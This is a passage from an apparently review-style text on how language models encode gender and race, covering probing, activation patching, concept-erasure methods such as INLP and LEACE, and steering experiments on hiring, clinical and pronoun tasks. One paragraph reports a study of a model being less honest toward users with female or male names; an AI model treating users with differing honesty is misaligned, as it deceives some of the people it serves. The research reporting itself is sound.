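The probe beat the model by about 30%, in line with Jahanparast and colleagues' finding. But averaging the other groups' answers, regardless of who was answering, did much better than either. Robbani then ranked the groups on each question. The probes' rankings had almost no correlation with the real ones (between −0.05 and 0.07), and the model's own answers did slightly better (0.06 to 0.11). Correlations above 0.8 were possible despite the survey's sampling error. The probe's advantage therefore came from predicting how people in general answer each question, as in the example with 65%. This may also explain the advantage that Jahanparast's group found, depending on which questions and groups their probes were trained on. To rule it out, they would need to compare their probes with the same baseline.

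A model's arrangement of groups can be accurate even when its rankings are useless, because the arrangement averages over hundreds of questions. The model can place young Democrats closer to middle-aged Democrats than to old Republicans without containing precise information about what each group thinks of a particular issue, such as self-driving cars.

### Does the model use the map?

In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it couldn't have helped with the task. Probes could still predict that property from the models' activations, so the model might not use Robbani's map either.

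Robbani began with the simplest causal test, which was to replace the whole identity in the prompt. If p̂_A and p̂_B are the model's predictions when the prompt describes group A or group B, the benefit of naming the right group is

W(p̂_A, p_B) − W(p̂_B, p_B),

where p_B is how group B really answered. This averaged about 0.004, while the model's total error was about 0.37. Swapping the identity therefore moved the predictions towards the right answer by less than 2% of their error. A second estimate, on other questions, gave 3.2%, and a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions gave 3.9%.

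These percentages may understate how much the model responds to identity. They are measured against the model's error, which is large for reasons unrelated to the groups, so even a model that reproduced every difference between groups could get a low percentage. It would be fairer to compare the change in the model's answers with the real difference between the groups. In one example from the paper, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points and the model's answers moved by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the real gap. That is still a poor result, though not close to zero, and it is only one example. The overall figure also hides variation between traits. By the second estimate, swapping race and ideology moved the predictions by 9.2% of their error, compared with 1.0% for education and income.

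Robbani used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, to find out where identity enters the computation. While the model processed a prompt about one group, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads of a layer at the token that stated the identity with the outputs from a prompt about a different group. Robbani did this for 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per combination of attributes, then checked whether the answers moved towards those of the second group.

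Patching at layer 11 had its clearest effect for race and ideology, where it produced about 42% of the shift that came from swapping the identity in the prompt (p = 0.002). This was the only result that stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests, even though race and ideology had one of the least faithful arrangements. Age and party had one of the most faithful, and patching produced a similar share of the shift (41%), but the effect was too inconsistent to stay significant after the correction. For education and income, patching had no reliable effect at any layer. Patching head 16 alone never helped, and for race and religion it moved the answers slightly in the wrong direction in all 12 pairs.

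So faithfulness and use don't always go together, at least in this model. The evidence that they are unrelated in general is much weaker, because it rests on only six combinations. Patching one layer could also miss information that the model stores across many layers. That is a real possibility for education and income, since most of Mistral's heads match the survey reasonably well on those attributes, and the unpatched layers could still supply the original identity. Robbani patched two layers together only for age and party, where patching the second layer added little effect.

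The causal tests cover one 7-billion-parameter model, and all the survey data come from one American organisation. The tests also use the model's probabilities for the answer letters, which can differ from the answers it would write out. Robbani is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, so a replication by another team, with more pairs of groups and a second model, would be valuable.

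Jahanparast and colleagues were more positive about whether models use the information that probes find. They trained sparse autoencoders on their models' activations, found features of attention heads that responded selectively to particular groups, and showed that manipulating these features moved the models' answers closer to a group's answers or further from them. This is compatible with Robbani's result because the interventions differ in strength. Steering can amplify a feature well beyond its normal level, while ordinary patching inserts only what the model would have computed for another group. Strong steering may therefore reveal a connection that the model hardly uses when it answers normally. But amplification alone isn't enough to move answers toward a group's, since when Robbani made the change five times as large, the answers moved away from the target group's in all three combinations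 tested.

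## Can a category be erased from a model's activations?

If a model uses a representation of gender, removing that representation should change what the model does. In concept erasure, researchers change the activations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen label from them, and try to change as little else as possible. A company might want this so that its software can sort job applications without relying on gender, while an interpretability researcher might want to see how a model behaves without a certain piece of information. Erasure is also a demanding test of the idea that gender is a direction, since removing the right direction should leave no trace of gender.

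### The 2016 projection

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to erase gender from word vectors. They extracted a gender direction from ten pairs of words, then set the component along it to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. This changed "nurse" but not "mother". They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as "he" and "she". "Nurse" now scored zero on the gender direction, so by that measure the method worked perfectly.

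Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender in the rest of the vector. They took the 500 words that originally scored as most male and the 500 most female, leaving out words like "father" and "queen", and had an algorithm sort the treated vectors into two clusters without seeing any labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, down from 99.9% before treatment. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words then predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. They also tested vectors from a 2018 method designed to concentrate gender in one coordinate during training, so that users can drop it. On those vectors, the clusters were 85.6% accurate and the classifier 96.5%.

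The projection had changed only one of 300 dimensions, so most distances between words stayed about the same. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program for screening CVs could learn from words like these to favour men.

Some of this is hard to call a failure, because the original aims conflict. Bolukbasi's group wanted to weaken gender associations among neutral words, but also to keep words about fashion together and words about football together. If each group stays together, an algorithm that looks for two clusters will probably still separate them. Gonen and Goldberg's most female words included "sew", "diets" and "bra", and their most male words included "rookie" and "teammates", so a classifier could sort them by topic. Their result shows convincingly that one direction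 doesn't hold everything associated with gender, but it doesn't show how much of the remainder is bias.

### Dozens of directions, or one?

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used classifiers to find the directions instead of choosing word pairs by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict the label, removes the probe's direction from all the activations, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs left it at 80.7%. The group concluded that gender was spread over dozens or even hundreds of perpendicular directions.

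*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) found that removing one direction from word vectors was enough to bring linear gender classifiers down to about 50% accuracy. INLP hadn't managed this after removing 20 directions, and removing even ten of the principal components that the 2016 method would use barely affected gender prediction. The paper's algorithm, R-LACE, alternates between adjusting a probe to predict gender as well as possible and adjusting which directions to remove so that the probe predicts as badly as possible.

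They also tested the methods on short biographies, which BERT had encoded as vectors of 768 numbers (reduced to 300 before the erasure).

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Guessing the commonest label | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

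The six sentences about engineers and nurses show why INLP removes more than it needs to. The least-squares probe puts all its weight on the pronoun coordinate, so the first round ablates that coordinate. The remaining occupation coordinates are 3, 3 and 1 for "he" and 3, 1 and 1 for "she". A second probe can still classify four of the six sentences correctly from these, so the second round ablates occupation too, and nothing is left. Ablating the mean difference once would have stopped a linear probe from lowering its loss and would have kept occupation.

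Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, confirmed this on word vectors. Removing the mean difference just once hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations, but they doubt that it did so by finding subtler forms of bias, since most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. Researchers now use INLP mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

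### Equal averages

A label is linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it with a lower loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this is true exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. Guarding a two-class label therefore requires removing only one direction, the difference between the class means, and guarding a k-class label requires removing at most k − 1 directions.

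If all groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier gives them all the same average score. Loss functions such as the logistic loss are convex, meaning their graphs curve upwards, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. The classifier's loss is therefore no lower than that of a constant guess that gives everybody the average score. Conversely, if the averages differ along some direction, putting a little weight on that direction reduces the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

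Ablating the mean difference from the six sentences leaves them all on one line:

| Sentences | Before | After | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with "he", engineer | (3, 3) | (−0.6, 1.8) | 6 |
| One with "he", nurse | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One with "she", engineer | (1, 3) | (−0.8, 2.4) | 8 |
| Two with "she", nurse | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.6) | 2 |

The positions are 6, 6 and 0 for "he" and 2, 2 and 8 for "she". Both average 4, so gender is linearly guarded. A cut at 4 still classifies four of the six sentences correctly, but it doesn't lower the loss, because the two mistakes add more loss than the four correct answers remove. For example, a logistic classifier that assigns each male engineer a 73% chance of "he" has to assign the male nurse 12%. Its average loss is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess of 50%. *Null It Out* defines guarding by accuracy instead of loss,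 so by its definition gender isn't guarded in these sentences.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUC, which measures ranking, can also stay above chance when the averages are equal. Here the "she" sentence is further along the line than the "he" sentence in five of the nine possible pairs. A nonlinear classifier can get all six sentences right by learning that 0 and 6 mean "he" and that 2 and 8 mean "she". Occupation is still perfectly readable, since the engineers are at 6 and 8 and the nurses at 0 and 2.

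### The smallest edit

Ablation moves the activations more than it has to. Belrose and colleagues worked out the smallest change that guards a label, among all changes that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. They named it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. W whitens the data, rescaling and mixing the numbers until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part along directions in which the classes' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result, which is the part of x that a linear classifier could use.

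With two classes, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − d · [w · (x − μ)] / (w · d),

where d is the mean difference and w the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses both of the "gender directions" from the first example. The probe's weights, (1, 0), measure how far a sentence is from the average, and the mean difference, which we can scale to (1, 1/3), is the direction in which to move it back. Each "he" sentence moves by −(1, 1/3) and each "she" sentence by +(1, 1/3), after which all six have a pronoun coordinate of 2. The mean squared distance moved is 1.11. Dropping a perpendicular to a line through the overall average would give 1.2, and plain ablation, which pulls everything towards zero, gives 7.6.

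*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept by removing its steering direction is a special case of LEACE, in which the activations are already whitened and centred on zero. In that case, the probe and the mean difference point the same way, so removing either has the same effect. LEACE doesn't need R-LACE's repeated training and is about a hundred times faster. It is still the usual choice for linear erasure, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses it as its main method. That paper also describes a variant, SPLINCE, which erases one label while preserving the activations' covariance with another that is still needed, such as profession.

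### Erased overall, readable among engineers

LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance on BERT's vectors for the biographies. Without refitting, a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% on the original vectors to 77.3% on the erased ones. For each profession, Belrose's group measured bias as the gap between the shares of women and men the classifier labelled correctly. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased vectors brought it back up to 0.158 and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

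One possible reason is that guardedness is a property of the whole dataset and needn't hold within each profession. In the table above, the engineers are at 6 and 6 for "he" and 8 for "she", so a cut at 7 separates "he" from "she" perfectly. A cut at 1 does the same for the nurses. If a firm used the erased activations only for engineers, a linear classifier could therefore still recover gender.

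Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem in 2020 and trained each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, so that gender would become unreadable within professions too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes global guardedness from a constraint that must hold separately within each task-relevant group.

### Non-linear erasure

Linear guardedness is mainly useful if a linear classifier comes next, as the 2020 paper warned. In that paper, a small neural network recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, and the 2022 paper reported over 90% after R-LACE. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so in principle they could recover the label too.

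Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the groups' whole distributions match, and not just their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a subspace in which the groups look alike and discards all the other dimensions. It compares groups A and B with the measure

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b),

where a and a′ are two members of A, b and b′ are two members of B, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If members of A are no more like each other than like members of B, and likewise for B, the result is zero. With the right similarity function, this happens only when the two distributions are the same. The method works best after LEACE has first removed the linear information.

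The next table compares LEACE, LEOPARD and KRaM, an earlier method that trains a neural network to rewrite the activations. In each case, the researchers trained a new non-linear classifier on the resulting activations.

| What one can recover | Original | LEACE | KRaM | LEOPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of words, two labels (chance 50%) | 100% | 96.3% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| Gender of words, three labels (chance 33.3%) | 100% | 81.1% | 36.1% | 36.3% |
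| People's ratings of word similarity (correlation) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gender in biographies (chance 53.5%) | 99.4% | 98.6% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| Profession in biographies | 80.0% | 79.8% | 51.4% | 65.5% |
| "Race" in tweets (chance 50%) | 88.0% | 84.5% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| Sentiment in tweets | 75.8% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 70.2% |

LEACE hardly affects what a non-linear classifier can recover. The other two methods reduce the classifier's accuracy to near chance, but they also remove useful information, especially about professions. To reach near-chance accuracy, LEOPARD kept 125 of 300 dimensions for the words, 150 of 768 for the biographies and only 15 of 300 for the tweets. Removing one direction is therefore enough to hide a two-way gender label from linear classifiers, but hiding it from non-linear ones requires removing hundreds, at least when erasing by dropping dimensions.

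The words count as male, female or neutral according to their scores on the gender direction itself, so "neutral" means a weak association with either gender, not a third gender. Recovering the label with 96.3% accuracy may again mean recognising that a word belongs to fashion or football. The tweets' "race" labels record whether each tweet is in African American or Standard American English, which is why they are harder to predict than gender in the first place.

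In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a method that keeps much more of the useful information. An encoder network turns each activation into a code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the activation from the code together with the label. Because the decoder gets the label anyway, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

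reconstruction error + λ × (statistical dependence between code and label),

and a larger λ makes erasure stronger. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, a non-linear classifier could predict gender from the code with about 56% accuracy and profession with about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, the best previous method reached about 61% for profession, even though it had used profession labels in training. Results were similar for vectors from three other models. With a LLaMA model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender was still predictable at about 63%.

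Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code keeps all the other information in the activation. The proof assumes that this other information is also independent of the label. Gender and occupation don't meet this condition. If many more nurses than engineers are women, no method can hide gender completely and still distinguish nurses from engineers perfectly. In a simulation, the researchers made one of three hidden quantities depend more and more on a four-way label. As the dependence grew, the code lost more of that quantity, but it kept the other two almost perfectly and never revealed the label.

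A classifier can also fail while the information is still there. Earlier work often relied on probes with a single layer, which can make an eraser look better than it is, so Simai's group used probes with five hidden layers. Their theorem describes ideal conditions that training may not reach. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every possible non-linear classifier without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the label in something like encrypted form.

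### Did the model use the label?

Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which uses erasure to test whether a model relies on a piece of information. The researcher erases a label from the activations at some layer, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Almost any damage makes predictions worse, so the researcher also has to measure the effect of removing the same number of random dimensions. Tam's ablation of a party direction was an informal version of this test without the random comparison.

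The original experiments used INLP. When Belrose's group repeated them on BERT with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the conclusion depended on the erasure method. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11. The INLP result is hard to interpret because INLP removed so much besides part of speech. Linear probes predict parts of speech best at layers before 11, so the layer where a label is easiest to predict may not be the one where it matters most.

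Erasing at one layer also leaves the others intact. Belrose and colleagues therefore used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer, working from the first to the last and fitting each eraser to activations that the previous ones had already changed. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random dimensions had no effect. Another linear eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech. LEACE may also exaggerate this dependence. In the two largest Pythia models, it raised the loss above 3, but a model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should still be able to reach 2.66 by predicting each token from its frequency alone.

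The test could give a false positive for gender. Suppose, as in the first example, that the later layers ignore the pronoun coordinate and choose the next word from the occupation coordinate. LEACE moves the male engineer's occupation coordinate from 3 to 2.67 and the female engineer's from 3 to 3.33. The output would change, and a researcher would conclude that the model uses gender when it uses only occupation. If the output did not change, the model might still use gender through non-linear information that LEACE leaves in place. Belrose and colleagues want their method tested on concepts narrower than parts of speech. For gender, the obvious measure is how well the model predicts pronouns, because the average loss over all words would hardly change.

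### What has been erased?

LEACE's guarantee applies to a column of labels in a dataset. Whether it also applies to gender depends on what those labels record and on what one counts as part of gender.

In the six sentences, there are two reasonable ways to remove gender. Ablating the pronoun coordinate makes a male and a female engineer identical, but men remain more likely to be engineers, so occupation still partly predicts gender. Removing the mean difference makes the group averages equal, but only by making the female engineer look more like an engineer than the male one. Doing both would leave nothing. The right edit depends on whether the link with occupation is part of gender, as it may be on Haslanger's account, or only a correlate, as on the biological account.

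It is also unclear whether erasing one cue for race removes the others. In an earlier example, the representations of Black and White users differed by (1, 1, 0) when names signalled race and by (1, 0, 1) when dialect did, with the first coordinate standing for race itself. Ablating the name direction changes the dialect difference to (0.5, −0.5, 1). Names no longer distinguish the two groups, but dialect still does, and half of its race coordinate remains. Researchers could test this on a real model by fitting LEACE to users who state their race, then checking whether a new probe can still predict race from surnames. If it can't, that would be some evidence that LEACE removed something more general than the wording of the statements.

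A method can erase the information about who has a feature by giving the feature to everyone. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove the information about who was wearing glasses from photographs of faces by erasing a single direction. The resulting images showed something like dark glasses on every face. A classifier could no longer tell who had originally worn glasses, but a person looking at the images would still see them.

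### Erasure as a harm

In social science and in much writing about AI bias, erasure instead means making a group, its language or its history invisible, as when a newspaper calls a bisexual athlete gay. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, define this erasure as playing down some target, compared with an alternative that would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern. Their definition also takes into account what a text could be expected to include, so a summary doesn't erase someone's nationality if the original article never mentioned it.

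They set aside the technical sense of erasure, but removing a group from a model's activations might also remove it from what the model writes. They cite research showing that blocklists meant to prevent harmful speech can also prevent speech about race. A model whose activations no longer distinguish racial groups might likewise summarise an article about discrimination without saying who suffered it. If an eraser is fitted to two gender labels, its guarantee doesn't cover non-binary people, who have no label in the data.

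## What changes when a model is pushed along a gender or race direction?

If steering along a direction changes what a model writes, the model's later layers must respond to something along that direction, which a probe alone can't show. That something may not be gender, because a gender direction can also encode occupation, as in the six-sentence example. It therefore matters what else steering changes.

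Steering can also change how a probe classifies speakers while doing little to reduce the gap in errors between groups. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) steered speech recognition models by pushing the activations for a group of speakers with more errors towards those for a group with fewer. In one model, pushing the activations for men's recordings towards those for women's raised the share that a probe at the next layer classed as female from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer, that share was about 40% with or without steering, and the model got 36.9% of words wrong instead of 36.8%. The best of 22 follow-up runs closed less than a tenth of the error gap between Spanish and English speakers.

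### Pronouns and job titles

Cyberey and colleagues used their weighted gender directions to change models' answers as well as to predict them. They replaced each activation h at one layer with

h′ = h + λ × (the part of h along the direction).

Setting λ to −1 ablates the direction, removing the component along it, and setting λ to −2 reverses that component's sign. The bias score is again the probability of a female answer minus that of a male one, summarized here by its root mean square over all the prompts. Ablation lowered the root mean square in all eight models, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B.

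The direction clearly affects the answers, but the score is a poor measure of bias. The prompts asked which gender a sentence indicated, and about half of the sentences still contained words like "she". A model that always reported the stated gender and never guessed would score about 0.7, higher than any of the eight models scored before treatment. Mistral-Nemo's score of 0.02 means it had almost stopped reporting gender even when the sentence stated it.

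The tests on new tasks are more informative. In one, Qwen-1.8B had to fill in a missing pronoun, for example in a sentence about a surgeon reassuring a patient. A sentence's position along the direction correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for a female pronoun. But most sentences fell on the female side of zero, including many where the model preferred "he", so ablation didn't correct those enough, and a stronger push didn't help. The direction carried over to the new task, but its zero point had to be reset, which the researchers did by subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences. The intervention then worked better. With λ at −2, the model's preferences roughly reversed, which is good evidence that its choice of pronoun depends on the direction.

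In the other task, the model had to say what someone with a given first name did for a living. The gaps between men's and women's names were largest for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Ablation narrowed most of these gaps. It also made the model give men vaguer titles, such as "healthcare professional".

### Users who don't fit the stereotype

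In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) scripted 14,000 conversations to test whether a model retains what users say about themselves. In some, the user states their age, gender, race or social class, then spends six rounds asking about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a different group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design.

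Probes showed that all three models tested sometimes stopped representing the user's stated gender correctly. Llama 3.1 8B represented the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma 2 9B was affected for most groups, and its answers changed too. When users asked for things like a story or a recommendation, the share of answers mentioning the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the genders involved. When users asked "What is my gender?", the models hardly ever named the stereotyped one.

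The researchers then steered each model by adding the probe's weights for the group that the user had stated. By the end of the conversation, that group was the most likely completion of "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for race and other attributes) in more than 77% of cases. They had trained the probes on activations from this sentence, so that result isn't surprising. It is more impressive that the models also mentioned the stated group more often in their ordinary answers. But with stronger steering, the models brought up the user's identity more and more, until their answers contained nothing else. A user who mentions being Black may want the model to remember it without making every recommendation about it.

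When users hadn't stated a group, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the probe's "no information" class, but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned this class from introductions in which users said nothing about themselves, so its weights may detect that users haven't described themselves. Adding those weights wouldn't necessarily remove what the model had inferred from someone's hobbies.

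### A "Black" feature and predictions of violence

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace steered two Gemma 2 models with the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. For each of 500 summaries of hospital stays, the models had to give the patient's race and say whether the patient might become belligerent. Amplifying the feature made the smaller model call every patient Black. It also raised the share of patients considered at risk of belligerence by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Features for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

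The models may well associate Black patients with violence, but the same feature also responded to cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, so amplifying it may have suggested violence directly as well as through race. The researchers also chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how the models treat real patients. Writing the patient's race into the notes had much smaller effects, although those tests used different questions. When the question was whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, changing "white" to "African-American" multiplied the smaller model's odds of "yes" by about 1.16.

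Ablation worked best on an artificial task. Asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Ablating the feature reduced this to 46%, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. On realistic notes, ablating all the race features Ahsan and Wallace could find had almost no effect, but an instruction reduced the racial gap in four of five tests. They suggest that race may be more entangled with clinical concepts in these notes.

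### Simulated hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés for IT jobs, changing only the names and pronouns. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated all groups almost equally. When the prompt also named the employer and quoted its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés.

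Karvonen and Marks calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. These varied the person's race and gender within the same scenario, which should keep qualifications out of the directions. In four open models, they then changed every activation v, at every layer and token, to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. Every candidate therefore gets a score halfway between the groups. (Setting the scores to zero instead made the Gemma 3 models unusable.) The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1.

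It also changed the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of all candidates they accepted for interview, as the table shows.

| Model | MMLU score | Accepted, short prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
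| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias. This can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma 3 12B. Even if the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, the most favoured group would be only about 12 points above the average, so treating everyone like that group would add about 12 points at most. The edit must also have made Gemma more likely to select candidates for interview in general, while it seems to have made Mistral less likely to. An employer might accept this for the sake of equal treatment, but a candidate whom Mistral now rejects could reasonably object.

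The project page for *Differential Dishonesty* reports a similar mixture of effects. Ablating a direction based on names in Gemma 2 2B narrowed the gap in the model's honesty toward users with male and female names by 62%, but it also reduced the variance of all the scores by 18.5%. A fall in variance of that size shrinks differences by about 10%, so general flattening explains only a small part of the narrower gap.

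### Side effects and random directions

Some of these changes might have happened with any direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested for this by steering three models along random directions as well as directions for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative. Another model rated the output for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random directions moved the ratings by about 0.007 points. The behaviour directions each changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Many of these changes followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser.

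Checking that two directions are nearly perpendicular doesn't rule out such side effects. The similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and the effects weren't always symmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues didn't study gender or race, but their results suggest that a gender direction could affect how competent a model's answers are even if it were perpendicular to a competence direction.

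Steering along a random direction sometimes has an effect too. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) steered models' beliefs about their users, and its learned vectors were only about twice as effective as random ones.

Steering along gender can also change a text's tone or leave the stereotype in place. Van Koevering and Field steered Llama along the difference between prompts written in women's and men's styles. A small push towards the women's style produced more hedging, and a large one produced degenerate text. As with their style probe, the direction may represent only hedging. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) used steering to rewrite stereotyped statements. The model turned "Boys are careless" into "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility," which removed the gender but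 kept the insult.

Reducing one bias can make others worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods on ten models. Two of the methods removed a direction for gender, race, religion or profession. The researchers measured all four kinds of stereotype and found that targeting one kind often increased another or made the model less coherent. However, they calculated the directions at the last layer and removed them from earlier layers too, where the same concept may lie in a different direction. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing the wrong direction rather than from any link between the categories. Other methods can have similar side effects. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found that training models to be less biased about gender made them more biased about physical appearance when the context was ambiguous.

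### Does it matter whether the direction is race?

An engineer could reply to the philosophers that it doesn't matter what the direction represents if editing it makes a model treat equally qualified people equally. Karvonen and Marks take roughly this view, since they want to stop race and gender from influencing decisions without erasing everything the model knows about them.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) steers models along a dialect direction and explicitly does not treat dialect as a proxy for racial identity. Given a text in African American English, most of the six models tested favoured a Standard English continuation. Steering towards African American English raised the share of matching continuations by 18 to 24 percentage points, for example from 39% to 58% in Phi-4. After a text in Standard English, the steered Phi-4 still chose Standard English 89%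 of the time. If steering had shifted the odds equally in both cases, that share would have fallen to about 79%. So steering mostly made the model follow the dialect of the text, as the researchers intended. The side effects were small in most models, but Phi-3's perplexity on Standard English, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by 19%.

The engineer's reply works well as long as the cues stay the same, but employers can't control how applicants signal their race or gender. Removing names isn't enough to hide either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for Singapore and found that the models could still infer ethnicity from the languages applicants spoke and gender from their hobbies and activities.

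Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on a new cue by replacing candidates' names with membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The edit removed most of this preference, even though its directions came from scenarios that didn't use colleges to signal race. Like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's result for surnames, this suggests that different cues share a direction.

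Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, were less successful. They had Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B assess invented university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. They then searched for a part of the activation where swapping two applicants' values would have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. In Gemma, they used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, far more than a single direction. To remove the bias, they gave all applicants the same average values in those dimensions.

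Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions (0 or 100) for four applicants who differ only in race, averaged over many sets of qualifications. It can't exceed 50. The table gives Gemma's scores, with the percentage-point change in the overall acceptance rate in brackets.

| Test | No edit | Race dimensions averaged | Whole activation averaged | 500 random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
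| Admissions, original prompt | 13.5 | 5.8 (+5) | 11.9 (−1) | 0 (−55) |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | 20.7 (−38) | 4.0 (+6) |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | 15.2 (−8) | 6.5 (+23) |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | 5.1 (+16) | 23.0 (−5) |

A low score can be misleading, because a model that rejects everyone scores 0. In the first test, the model did reject everyone when the researchers removed random dimensions. The edit from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but removing random dimensions produced most of the same improvement. When the applicant's profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone.

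Stating the applicant's race reversed Gemma's preference for White names. It accepted only 19% of applicants described as White, compared with 57 to 71% of those in the other groups. Averaging the race dimensions raised the acceptance rate for White applicants to 69%. Averaging the whole activation, including whatever it contained about grades, reduced the bias about as much, so the improvement may have had little to do with race. In LLaMA, the edits didn't help in any of the new settings.

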